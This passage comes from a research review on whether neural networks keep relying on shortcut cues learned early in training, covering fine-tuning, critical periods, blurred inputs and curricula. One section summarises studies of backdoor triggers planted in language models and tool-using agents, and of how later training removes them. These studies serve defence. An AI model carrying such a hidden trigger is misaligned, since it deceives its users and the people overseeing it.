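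These corrections are useful to a developer, but they do not isolate what the network inherited from early training. MoCo could have learned the correlation between gender and eye bags from the later data alone, and making those data more balanced would also reduce any reliance learned that way. The early stage also differs from the one in Salman and colleagues' experiments. The gender-trained network had first learned to recognise gender, which made the cue easy to use, and it then learned to use gender as a sign of eye bags from the later data.

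### Do frozen layers explain the disagreement?

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. This explains part of the disagreement, because freezing determined whether a square lost its influence once it stopped predicting the label, and the square transferred less when all layers could change.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning occurs throughout the network, but the shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the cue. Training only the last layer leaves that encoding unchanged.

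Salman and colleagues still found inherited reliance on the square, on people beside dogs and on round yellow shapes when every layer was trainable, so frozen layers cannot explain these results. The cue was absent from the later data in all of these tests. A photograph without a yellow square, for example, gives the network no information about whether squares predict the label. Wang and Russakovsky's later images showed men and women throughout, so each image of a woman or man without eye bags gave the network some information about whether gender predicted eye bags.

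Gender also still predicted some attributes in the later data, so using it could still help their networks. Fine-tuning may do little to reduce reliance in that situation. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a vision transformer in which one attention head, a component that selects information from parts of the image, focused on written annotations in chest X-rays. It did so on 61.5 percent of the images before fine-tuning and on 62.5 percent after fine-tuning of all layers. Of the 123 images originally affected, 121 remained so. Because the annotations were still useful for the task, this result is not evidence that reliance outlasts a cue's usefulness.

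### Why clean data can leave a cue in place

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning on cue-free images changes inside a network. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. Two networks that name objects equally well are mechanistically dissimilar if changing the background makes only one of them fail.

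To compare networks, they draw a straight line between the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Every point on this line is itself a network. The two ends are linearly connected if the loss along the way never rises above a straight interpolation between the losses at the ends:

$$L(\theta(t)) \le (1-t)\,L(\theta_1) + t\,L(\theta_2).$$

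A rise above it is a loss barrier. Reordering the units in a layer can create a barrier without changing what a network computes, so the researchers also matched up the units before drawing the line. They conjecture that if a barrier remains after this matching, the two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They proved this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and supported it with experiments on larger networks. Two networks without a barrier between them could still use different features.

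Lubana and colleagues' main cue was a 3 by 3 pixel box, placed on CIFAR-10 images at a position that depended on the class. They trained networks with the box on some or all of the images, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without it. At a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually remained linearly connected to the original and responded to the box in much the same way. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier separated the two networks, and the fine-tuned one stopped responding to the box. Barsbey's finding that high learning rates favour core features is consistent with this.

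Surprisingly, networks that had seen the box on every image in the early stage were an exception, and even a small learning rate changed how they used their input. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a network had learned nothing about the objects, so it had to build a new mechanism to classify images without boxes. A network that had seen the box on only some images had already needed to recognise objects in the others. It could therefore fit the images without boxes with few changes, and training on them did not counteract its response to the box.

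In the two-weight model, learning the core feature never affects the weight of an absent cue. In a deep network, however, both features pass through shared layers, so extensive new learning about objects may disrupt the network's response to the cue as a side effect. The network could therefore lose its reliance on a cue more easily if the cue solved the whole early task than if it appeared in only part of the data.

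*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found a related minimal change in the opposite situation, where the later data contained the misleading cue. If a network already had a somewhat relevant ability, fine-tuning tended to add a small "wrapper" around it rather than replace it. Deleting the wrapper's units recovered the original ability, such as counting a particular symbol. A network can therefore behave differently after fine-tuning and still contain the old mechanism.

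### Moving the network away from its old solution

Lubana and colleagues used their analysis to design connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately creates a barrier between the new network and the old one. Its loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{barrier}} + \frac{1}{K}L_{\text{inv}}.$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on clean images, and *K* is the number of classes. For the second, training picks a random point on the line between the current and original weights, usually near the middle, and measures the loss there on images with the cue:

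$$L_{\text{barrier}} = \mathbb{E}_t\,\bigl|\,1 - L_{\text{cue}}(\theta(t))\,\bigr|.$$

Minimising this expression pushes the loss at that point towards 1, so the network has to leave the region of its old solution. The barrier does not determine where the network should go, and it could form simply because the network learns to avoid whichever class the cue indicates. The third part guards against this by comparing the network's average representation of each class with and without the cue:

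$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert m_k^{\text{cue}} - m_k^{\text{clean}} \rVert^2.$$

Lubana and colleagues tested the method with 2,500 clean images. The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with boxes on 60 percent of the images. In the last column, the box stays but the object behind it is random, so the score is in effect a cue-choice rate, and chance is 10 percent.

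| Later training | Correct, no box | Correct, matching box | Correct, random box | Follows the box, random object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| The same without the barrier loss | 75.8% | 93% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
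| Training from random weights | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network correctly classified the object in about three-quarters of the clean images, but it still almost always predicted the box's label when the box and the object indicated different labels. Training from random weights avoided the shortcut but gave much lower accuracy, so a developer with few clean images would want to keep the pretrained network.

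At the higher of the two learning rates, reliance fell as boxes became more common in the early stage. The network followed the box 83.4 percent of the time after early training with boxes on 60 percent of the images, and 46.6 percent after training with boxes on 90 percent. This fits the idea that a network with more to learn about objects is more likely to stop relying on the cue as it learns. The trend did not appear at the lower learning rate or in a third dataset that used pictures of clothing as the cue.

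Connectivity-based fine-tuning almost eliminated reliance on the box, but unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it used images with the cue in both of its extra losses, so it does not test what happens when the cue is absent. On CIFAR-10, matching the average representations raised accuracy with a random box from 23.6 to 69.3 percent, and the barrier added only about four points more. The barrier mattered much more on CIFAR-100, where this accuracy was 12.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 17.5 percent without the barrier and 36.4 percent with the full method.

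The correction was incomplete on CIFAR-100 with boxes on 90 percent of the early images, where the corrected network still followed the box 46 percent of the time. Without the third part of the loss, some networks learned to avoid the cue's class. On one dataset, a matching cue lowered accuracy from 71.3 to 20.1 percent.

### Cues carried between tasks

Lee and colleagues also trained networks on ten successive tasks with colour as the cue. The first task had a strong colour bias, while the other nine had an even split of colour and greyscale images. In the tenth task, these networks still relied more on colour than networks whose first task had been unbiased. The difference was largest for training methods that strongly protect earlier knowledge, because these methods can't distinguish a shortcut from the rest of what the network has learned and so preserve it too.

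Colour was still present in the later tasks but no longer correlated with the label, and some of the bias remained after a single unbiased task, even with plain fine-tuning. This is a second exception to the two-weight model's prediction. However, the classes changed with each task, so the later images never directly tested the old link between colour and a particular class. Training on them could only discourage the network from using colour to distinguish the new classes.

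Training on a biased second task also made the network rely more on colour when it returned to images from an unbiased first task. This effect was largest with plain fine-tuning and smallest when the old network was frozen. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because training that readily overwrites an old shortcut also lets a new one spread to tasks the network had learned without it.

### Planted triggers in language models

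Some of the clearest recent evidence on absent and decorrelated cues comes from language models with backdoors. A backdoor trigger is a reliable cue while the backdoor is being planted, and later training can either leave the trigger out or pair it with normal behaviour. Unlike with an ordinary shortcut, there is usually no core feature that could predict the planted behaviour without the trigger.

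In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) compared further training without a trigger to further training in which the trigger no longer predicted the behaviour. They used six models from three families and triggers of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", which made a model continue an English text in French. For most of the triggers, they trained the behaviour into the models over 50 steps and then trained them for 20 more. In a control run, those 20 steps contained only ordinary web text, and the triggers kept working. In the other runs, 1 percent of the texts contained one of the triggers followed by the normal continuation, and that trigger stopped working.

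Each step used 1,024 texts, so about 200 corrective examples had an effect that some 20,000 ordinary texts did not. The learning rate and number of steps were the same, so the main difference was the presence of the trigger. The control run was short, though. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) continued clean training for at least 1,700 more steps and found that a language-switching trigger slowly weakened. Almost all the triggers had worked nearly perfectly at the start, but how fast they weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed them into the earlier data. Models that rely equally on a cue at the end of the early stage can therefore differ in how long that reliance lasts.

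Correcting one trigger, by training the model to ignore it, can also weaken another that is absent from the later data. Training one of Bouger and colleagues' models to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, but training it to ignore a trigger for the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost unchanged. Correcting one trigger weakened another more when the two corrections changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. All the main triggers had the same three-word form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that form.

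In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors, in which a trigger produces a trained response, in a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. They then taught the model a different trigger with a different response. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors, even though the original trigger was absent from the new data. In other cases, the original trigger began to produce the new response. When they next trained the model to ignore the new trigger, almost all of the remaining original backdoors stopped working too. Therefore, although training can't directly correct a network's response to a cue that is absent from the data, training on a similar cue can still disrupt that response.

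### Sorting the results

The table arranges the main results by the state of the cue in the later data, the layers that could change and the number of later examples.

| Early cue | Later data | Trainable layers | Later examples | Reliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People beside dogs (Salman and colleagues) | Absent | Last or all | 970 | Strong |
| Box (Lubana and colleagues) | Absent | All | 2,500 | Strong at lower learning rates |
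| Yellow shape (Salman and colleagues) | Absent | Last or all | 50,000 | Clear |
| Three-word trigger (Bouger and colleagues) | Absent | All | About 20,000 | Unchanged |
| Yellow square (Salman and colleagues) | Decorrelated | Last | Not given | Partly removed |
| Yellow square (Salman and colleagues) | Decorrelated | All | Not given | Removed |
| Three-word trigger (Bouger and colleagues) | Shown with normal text | All | About 200 with the trigger | Removed |
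| Gender, for age (Salman and colleagues) | Decorrelated | Last or all | 10,000 | Some remained |
| Colour (Lee and colleagues) | Decorrelated, new classes | All | One task | Some remained |
| Gender, for other attributes (Wang and Russakovsky) | Often partly predictive | All | 1,024 | Higher on 4 of 11 attributes |

The presence of the cue in the later data explains more of the pattern than the other two conditions. Trainable layers help reduce reliance on the cue, but the later data must include examples where the cue is wrong. More examples help mainly when they contain the cue. Longer training without the cue may still weaken reliance on it through weight decay or interference, as the slow decline of the language-model trigger suggests.

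The remaining exceptions are gender and colour, which kept some influence even though the later data were balanced and all layers could change. Unlike a small square, both cues affect most of the image, and a network may use the same internal features for the cue and the core task. For example, old faces and male faces may share features that a network cannot separate in about 200 updates. Continuing the balanced training and repeating the conflict test at intervals would show whether the remaining reliance is permanent or only slow to disappear.

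## Whether an input weakened or decorrelated early stays underused

A network may keep underusing an input that was blurred, missing or unreliable early in training, even after the input becomes fully informative. If so, making a shortcut cue unreliable early on could reduce the network's later reliance on it. Most experiments on this question weaken a useful input, where neglect hurts performance, so they provide only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

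### Blurred images and critical periods

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a cataract in infancy, which can permanently weaken a child's sight if surgeons remove it too late. They blurred CIFAR-10 photographs by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They trained a convolutional network on the blurred images for a varying number of epochs, then on sharp images for 160 more. The comparison network trained only on the sharp images, for the same 160 epochs.

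The damage was lasting if the blur continued beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, and in the worst cases the final error rate tripled. Achille and colleagues also applied 40 epochs of blur at different points in training. It did the most harm at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none once accuracy had levelled off. The damage was greater in deeper networks.

Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels early in training had no lasting effect. With permuted labels, the network could presumably still learn useful visual features and only had to match them to different labels later. Replacing the images with white noise was harmful, but less so than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur is worse because the network learns from it that photographs have no fine structure, while it learns nothing about photographs from noise. Consistent with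 this, the filters in the first layer stayed smooth after a long period of blur, even when the network had since trained on sharp images.

To follow these changes inside the network, they used the Fisher information of the weights, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's predictions. Its total over all weights is

$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)}\,\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \rVert^2,$$

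where *x* is an image and *y* is a label drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. In normal training, this total rose sharply in the early epochs and then fell, although accuracy kept improving slowly. The network was most sensitive to blur when the total was high.

Blur also moved the highest Fisher information from the middle layers to the upper layers, and the middle layers recovered only if the blur ended early. Achille and colleagues conclude that a network forms strong connections suited to its early data and then loses the ability to reorganise them. The timing is consistent with this, but a correlation between Fisher information and sensitivity does not establish that one causes the other.

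The falling learning rate might also explain the damage. It shrank by 3 percent per epoch, so a network that first saw sharp images at epoch 60 learned from them at about 16 percent of the initial rate. The critical period also appeared at a constant rate of 0.001, which rules out the decline as the only cause. But that rate was a fiftieth of the usual starting value, so the result doesn't show whether faster learning would have repaired the damage. Pawlak found that faster learning mostly did repair it, and that networks recovered better the higher the learning rate was after the blur ended. Lasting damage can also be largely avoided. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, reduced the blur gradually, replayed some blurred images later and lost little accuracy on clean photographs.

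### One blurred half

Blurring the whole image leaves the network with no better input to use. But a shortcut cue usually competes with a core feature. Kleinman and colleagues created such a competition in their 2022 paper on multisensory integration. They cut each CIFAR-10 photograph into left and right halves and fed each half to a separate pathway built from the early layers of an 18-layer network. The network added the pathways' outputs and processed the sum in shared layers.

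They first blurred only the right half, again reducing its resolution to a quarter in each direction. They then trained the network on two sharp halves for another 180 epochs. Across the dataset, the left and right halves are about equally informative and equally easy to learn, so a lasting preference for the left half had to come from the early blur.

They measured this preference with relative source variance. For each unit *i* in the last layer before the classifier, they held the left half fixed at one example *b* and substituted right halves *A* from many images. The variance of the unit's response is its source variance for the right half,

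$$V_{\text{right}} = \operatorname{Var}_A\bigl(f_i(A,b)\bigr),$$

where *f*ᵢ is the unit's response. Exchanging the roles of the halves gives *V*_left, and the relative source variance is

$$\text{RSV} = \frac{V_{\text{right}} - V_{\text{left}}}{V_{\text{right}} + V_{\text{left}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the unit responds only to the right half, −1 means it responds only to the left half, and 0 means it responds equally to both. If changing the right half produces a variance of 1 and changing the left half produces a variance of 9, the value is −0.8. The measure does not depend on how strongly the unit responds overall, so a unit that responds very weakly can have the same value as one that responds strongly.

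After normal training, the values clustered around 0. After a long enough period of blur, they clustered around −1, even though the network had since trained on sharp right halves for 180 epochs. Longer blur also lowered final accuracy, but much less than it changed the units. Half a photograph is often enough to recognise a ship or a horse, so the network could classify many images from the left half alone.

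A unit that responds weakly to the right half could still pass on enough information to identify the object. To check this, Kleinman and colleagues trained more networks, sometimes hiding one of the halves at random, and measured how much information about the class the representation contained from each half alone. After a long deficit, they could not recover the class from the right half, so the network had lost usable information from that half as well as responding to it more weakly.

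The right pathway may stay underused because, while the right half is blurred, the left pathway learns to predict the training labels and leaves little error for the right pathway to learn from. Kleinman and colleagues later found the same competition in deep linear networks, where blocking one pathway early gave the other a lasting advantage. In the image networks, a constant learning rate produced similar results, although at 0.0005 it was again far below the usual starting rate of 0.075. Kleinman and colleagues do not report resetting the learning rate when the blur ended, a test that would show whether Pawlak's remedy also works for a neglected pathway.

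### Halves from different images

Blurring made one half of the image less informative. In another test, Kleinman and colleagues kept both halves sharp but took them from different photographs during the early stage. The correct label was that of one of the two photographs, chosen at random. If the left half showed a cat and the right half a lorry, the correct answer was sometimes "cat" and sometimes "lorry".

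After a long early stage of this kind, followed by normal training, some units responded only to the left half and the rest only to the right. Final accuracy fell again, but less than after blur. The network still used both halves but had not learned to combine them, much as people with a childhood squint can see with each eye but may lack stereoscopic vision.

Of their experiments, this one is closest to an early decorrelated cue, but the resemblance is limited. The network had separate outputs for the left half, the right half and the pair, and training corrected only the output that matched the source of the label. In effect, the network learned from a fully reliable label for one half at a time. If it had used a single output for both halves, each half would have matched the label about 55 percent of the time: 50 percent because the label came from that half, and 5 percent because the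 label came from the other half but both photographs belonged to the same class, out of ten.

The deficit therefore removed the relation between the halves without making either less reliable. It also favored processing them separately, because a unit that mixed a cat with a lorry would add noise to both outputs. The result is evidence of a lasting failure to integrate two inputs, but much weaker evidence that a network would keep ignoring a cue that had once been unreliable.

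### Video frames and a way to prevent the damage

For photographs, the network could compensate by using each half separately. Kleinman and colleagues next chose a task where this works less well, recognising 400 kinds of human action from two frames of a video. One frame might show a person beside an open door, but both frames are needed to tell whether the person is opening or closing it. The researchers trained a vision transformer on this task for 120 epochs. For 20 of those epochs, they paired frames from unrelated videos and took the label from either video at random.

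When the mismatched pairs came during the sensitive early period, final accuracy fell by up to 20 percent. The damage therefore also occurs in transformers, and it is much easier to see when the answer depends on combining the inputs.

When the same kind of network first learned to reconstruct images, it was much more robust, and an early period of mismatched frames had little effect on the final result. Kleinman and colleagues hid 75 percent of the patches in the two frames, trained the network to fill them in, and then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs to name actions. A visible patch in one frame often helps to predict a hidden patch in the other, so reconstruction encourages the network to learn how the frames relate even if one frame is enough to identify the action.

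They attribute the robustness to reduced competition between the inputs. The comparison supports this, but other conditions also differed. After 200 epochs of mismatched frames, the reconstruction network trained on matched frames for 600 epochs, compared with 100 for the supervised network. It also saw no labels during the mismatched stage, so it could not learn a rule for naming actions from unrelated frames. Giving a supervised network an equally long recovery would help separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra training.

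Even without a deficit, the units of the reconstruction network fell into two groups that favoured different frames, and fine-tuning made them only slightly more balanced. Relative source variance that favours one input is therefore not always a sign of damage. The blurred-half result is more convincing evidence of damage because almost all the units favoured the same half, and the class could no longer be recovered from the other.

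### Features that were irrelevant at first

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested features that were visible from the start but unrelated to the label. They trained small networks to classify cartoon insects that varied in three two-valued features, such as wing shape. One group of networks first learned a rule that used a single feature, so the other two were uncorrelated with the label. The other group first learned an XOR rule that required two features. Both groups then learned the same new task, in which one feature gave the right answer for six of the eight insects, but classifying the remaining two required the other features.

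At the end of the new task, networks from the single-feature group classified 70.8 percent of the exceptions correctly, and those from the XOR group classified 73.8 percent correctly. Rubruck and colleagues propose that a network compresses features it does not need, and that these features then barely activate its units and produce weak gradients when they become useful. After single-feature training, the networks' internal responses to the eight insects varied along little more than one dimension, compared with almost three after XOR training.

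Introducing the exceptions gradually raised test accuracy on them by 5.1 points after single-feature training and by 1.8 points after XOR training. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer at its random starting weights, so that it could not compress anything, the benefit was the same after both kinds of training. This makes compression a plausible cause of the difference.

The remaining three-point disadvantage may reflect slow learning rather than permanent neglect, because it is small and the later task lasted only 240 trials. This experiment still tests early decorrelation more directly than the one with mismatched halves, because the features were visible but uninformative before they became useful, and both groups had the same later task.

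### Late inputs in larger models

Models that process both text and images offer a larger-scale parallel, since developers often train them on text before adding images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Meta, 2026) compared models first trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. All of them then trained on 200 billion tokens of mixed text and images. The image-only layers started from random weights in every model, so they had the same opportunity to learn.

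The longer a model had trained on text alone, the weaker the activity in its image layers and the less it attended to the image, both when describing pictures and when generating them. The paper calls this vision laziness and suggests that a model with strong language ability can often predict what comes next from the text, so it relies less on the image. This resembles the neglect of the blurred half, but weak activity does not prove that the image has little influence on the answers. Swapping the image while keeping the text the same would test reliance more directly.

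In a related experiment with a fixed total of one trillion tokens, models that were given images later did worse on most visual tasks. However, a model that began with 800 billion tokens of text saw only a fifth as much image data as one that trained on both from the start, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of exposure. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) found a smaller advantage for starting earlier. For a model with one billion weights, adding images 80 percent of the way through pretraining improved results by 2 percent on average over adding them afterwards.

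Model size may affect how long early neglect lasts. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) found that small image networks that first memorised random labels later performed worse on the real task than networks of the same size that had learned the real task from the start. In wide networks, the difference almost disappeared. The small networks reused more of the units that had been most active on the early data, while wide networks could learn the later task with other units.

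Harwani and Zheng also found that language models of up to one billion weights had higher final losses on English text if they had first trained on code, mathematics or another language instead of English. The amount of English is a serious confound here too, because English made up 87.5 percent of all training steps for the models that started with it but 37.5 percent for the others. Replacing 30 percent of the steps with English batches throughout training reduced the loss but also raised the share of English to about 56 percent. These results support mixing later data into early training, but they do not establish how much of the benefit comes from its timing.

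### A new patch after training without it

Unlike these experiments, *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (Gu and Shi, 2025) introduced a shortcut cue to a network that had already learned to work without it. Gu and Shi trained an 18-layer network on eight broad classes of CIFAR-100 objects and then on four new ones. In the second stage, every image from two of the new classes had a small magenta patch in the top left corner. They compared this network with one trained from random weights on only the four new classes.

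They call their diagnostic the Einstellung Rigidity Index, after the psychologists' term for a habit that stops people from finding a better solution. It has three parts, all computed on the two classes with the patch:

- **Adaptation delay** is the number of epochs the pretrained network needs to reach a chosen accuracy, minus the number the new network needs.
- **Performance deficit** is the new network's final accuracy minus the pretrained network's.
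- **Relative reliance** compares how much accuracy each network loses when a black square covers the patch.

With Δ for a network's accuracy with the patch minus its accuracy with the patch covered, relative reliance is

$$SFR_{\text{rel}} = \Delta_{\text{pretrained}} - \Delta_{\text{new}}.$$

The table gives the average accuracy over four runs, with ordinary fine-tuning for the pretrained network.

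| Training | Patch visible | Patch covered | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes only | 62.8% | 60.8% | +2.0 points |
| Earlier classes without the patch, then new classes | 60.0% | 69.5% | −9.5 points |

The pretrained network reached 50 percent accuracy about eight epochs sooner, ended with a deficit of 2.8 points and had a relative reliance of −11.5 points. The article's text sometimes gives the deficit the opposite sign, but the accuracies in its table support a small deficit. Four methods designed to protect earlier learning also gave higher accuracy with the patch covered.

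The pretrained network was more sensitive to the patch than the new network. Removing the patch changed its accuracy by 9.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the new network. Its relative reliance was negative because it did better without the patch, but this does not mean it was protected from the patch's influence. Gu and Shi conclude that the patch distracted the pretrained network rather than serving as a shortcut.

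The design also gives the network little chance to use the patch as a shortcut. The same patch marks both classes, so it narrows four classes to two, and the network has to use the object to tell those two apart. With equally common classes, the patch provides one of the two bits needed to identify the class. The black square complicates the result further because it is also an unfamiliar mark in the same corner. The experiment shows that earlier training changed the network's response to a new cue, but not that the network underused a cue that was sufficient for the task. A different patch for each class would allow a conflict test.

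### Why the texture took over and the blurred half did not

The blurred half stayed underused through 180 epochs of normal training, but in Park and colleagues' photograph experiment, networks began using an initially decorrelated texture within one epoch of it becoming reliable. Three differences between the experiments may explain the contrasting results, though this is an inference because no experiment has varied them together.

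| Condition when the input improved | Blurred half | Decorrelated texture |
|---|---|---|
| Error left on the training images | Probably small after long blur | Large |
| Ease compared with the competing input | About equal | Much easier |
| Information added | Mostly overlapped with the other half | Enough to predict nearly every label |

The remaining error determines how strongly training pushes a network to change. Park and colleagues' networks still had large errors at the switch. A network that has trained for long with one sharp half may already fit most of its training images, even if it makes many mistakes on new ones. Kleinman and colleagues do not report the training error at the switch, so this part of the explanation is uncertain.

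How easy the input is to learn probably matters more. Once both halves were sharp, the right half was no easier to learn than the left, and the left had a head start. A texture overlay that is the same for every image of a class is much easier to learn than the varied shapes of dogs or ships. In the two-weight model, too, a cue that is easier to learn than the other input corrects most of the remaining error, while one that is equally easy can correct only half.

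Added information alone does not seem to be enough for recovery. Matched video frames contained information about motion that neither frame had alone, yet the supervised transformer never fully recovered from the early mismatch. Motion is harder to learn than the contents of a single frame, so the network may have fitted its training videos in other ways. The insect experiment falls between the two extremes. The features that had been irrelevant were needed to correct obvious errors but were no easier to learn than the others, and the networks recovered with a small disadvantage.

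Another possible explanation is the networks' design. The blurred half had its own early layers, which could remain poorly developed while the network relied on the other pathway. The texture and the object passed through the same layers, which had probably learned to detect textures during training on ordinary photographs. If so, the network only had to connect existing features to the labels, as it did after training with permuted labels.

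An experiment could separate these explanations. After a long period of blur, researchers could restore the right half in one network, and in another restore it with an added texture that identifies the class. If the second network quickly began to use the right half, an easy cue would be enough to overcome early underuse. If it did not, the poorly developed pathway would be the more likely cause. An unreliable start might then keep a network from relying on even an easy cue, provided the cue arrives through a separate pathway.

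## Degrading early images compared with decorrelating the cue

A long period of blurred images early in training can permanently harm a network, but several researchers have used short periods to prevent shortcuts. Newborns see a blurred world with little colour, and a network that starts the same way might learn shapes before finer details become available. This resembles starting with an unreliable cue, but decorrelating a cue changes which labels it appears with, while degrading an image makes its features harder to detect and leaves that pairing unchanged.

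### A blurred seven can still have stripes

Suppose every seven in the digit dataset has striped strokes. Blurring the images makes the sevens harder to recognise, but they all keep their stripes, so the match probability stays at *p* = 1. As long as a network can tell the ten blurred textures apart, the texture still provides all 3.32 bits of information about the digit. At *p* = 0.10, the texture provides no information about the digit, even when the images are sharp.

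How much texture survives depends on its scale. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and a width σ sets how far the average reaches. Stripes that repeat every λ pixels keep this fraction of their contrast:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}.$$

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels preserves 73 percent of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, but less than 1 percent in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. It can also close the small gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8, so it may hide the shape more than the texture.

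The two-weight model shows what this does to early learning. Let *a* be the fraction of the cue's strength that survives the degradation, and *b* the fraction of the core feature's. The weights grow in proportion to the degraded inputs, 3*a* and *b*. Clean images then multiply these weights by 3 and 1, so the cue's share of the output on clean matched images is

$$\frac{9a}{9a+b}.$$

| Early images | *a* | *b* | Cue's share on clean images |
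|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Both features halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Core feature halved | 1 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Cue halved | 0.5 | 1 | 82% |
| Cue removed | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In this example, when the cue and the core feature conflict, the network follows the core feature only if degradation has reduced the cue's strength relative to the core feature by more than eight-ninths. Degradation therefore has to remove nearly all of the cue. If it mostly hides the core feature instead, the network relies more on the cue.

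### Poor images with a perfectly reliable texture

Park and colleagues trained some networks on degraded images in which the texture still always matched the class. Before the biased stage, photograph networks trained this way chose the texture's class on 98.1 percent of conflict images and never chose the object's class. The rate with clean images at *p* = 1 was 100 percent, so degradation alone barely reduced reliance on the texture.

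The classifiers that they fitted on frozen encoders suggest why. The table gives their scores on photographs.

| Images used to fit the classifier | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Cue-choice rate | Accuracy without texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, *p* = 0.10 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| Clean, *p* = 1 | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |
| Degraded, *p* = 1 | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% | 12.9% |

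Without the texture, the classifiers fitted on degraded images did little better than guessing among ten classes. They had learned less about the objects than the classifiers fitted on clean images with the same perfectly reliable texture. The degradation apparently hid the object more than the texture, although the article's text does not specify how the images were degraded. Some of the drop could also come from the encoders, which may represent degraded and clean images differently.

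On digits, degradation raised conflict accuracy from 0.5 to 3.8 percent, but this is weak evidence that the classifiers used shape. They gave an answer other than the texture's digit on 20.4 percent of conflict images. If those answers had been spread evenly over the other nine digits, accuracy would have been about 2.3 percent by chance.

Park and colleagues compared classifiers with similar matched accuracy, since a classifier fitted at low reliability might seem to resist the shortcut only because it is worse at the task overall. With a vision transformer encoder, clean images at *p* = 0.50 gave 89.4 percent matched accuracy and 72.5 percent conflict accuracy, while degraded images at *p* = 1 gave 89.1 percent matched accuracy and 3.7 percent conflict accuracy.

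### Showing only the shape first

Removing visual detail from early images can help if the removed detail is the cue. In the task with four shapes and four textures, Park and colleagues tried curricula that began with silhouettes, masks, edges or a mixture of structural images. The mixture raised the small vision transformer's conflict accuracy to 64.3 percent and lowered its cue-choice rate from 93.7 to 12.8 percent. Degrading the images while leaving the texture predictive helped less than making the texture less predictive early in training.

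A silhouette is a very poor image, but it keeps the outline that the network needs and contains no texture, so the cue is absent rather than decorrelated. The two-weight model predicts the same benefit from removing the cue as from decorrelating it. The published scores don't show whether one works better, because they come from different networks.

### Starting with grey, blurred images

Cheon and Paik (2025), in *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks*, found a clear benefit from degrading early images. They trained networks on images that were grey and blurred at first, then gradually restored the colour and sharpness. The datasets were Colored MNIST, in which the colour of each handwritten digit strongly correlated with the digit, and Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which the type of distortion in each photograph strongly correlated with the object.

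This schedule gave similar accuracy to ordinary training when the cue matched the label and significantly higher accuracy when the cue conflicted with it. The conference abstract gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. A preprint by the same authors, *Gradual sensory maturation promotes abstract representation learning*, also compares networks with people and reports that both resisted misleading cues.

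The difference from Park and colleagues' result makes sense if what matters is whether the cue survives the degradation. Turning a red seven grey removes its hue but leaves its shape intact, while a texture overlay can remain intact without colour. In a four-class test with grey textures, Park and colleagues' frozen-encoder classifiers scored 81.4 percent on conflicts at *p* = 0.25 (the chance level for *p*), but only 2.6 percent at *p* = 1.

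The distorted photographs are a less certain fit, because blur would remove fine noise but leave changes in brightness or contrast visible. Separate results for each distortion would help test this, since the benefit should be largest for the distortions that blur removes.

Converting images to greyscale does not always remove a colour cue. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) reports that networks trained and tested on grey versions of coloured digits were much less biased. On a harder dataset with a colour bias, greyscale networks did better than ordinary ones but remained biased. One likely reason is that greyscale preserves differences in brightness. Under a common conversion formula, pure green becomes about five times as bright as pure blue, so a network could still tell them apart.

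Removing the colour early also does not explain why Cheon and Paik's networks resisted it after it returned. In Park and colleagues' photograph experiment, a reliable texture took over within one epoch. Digits are easier to recognise than photographed objects, so Cheon and Paik's networks may have had little error left for colour to correct. Coloured-digit datasets also usually contain a small share of images whose colour conflicts with the digit, and these continue to penalise a colour rule after the colour returns. Cheon and Paik's abstract does not give the length of training with full colour, so the benefit might shrink with further training.

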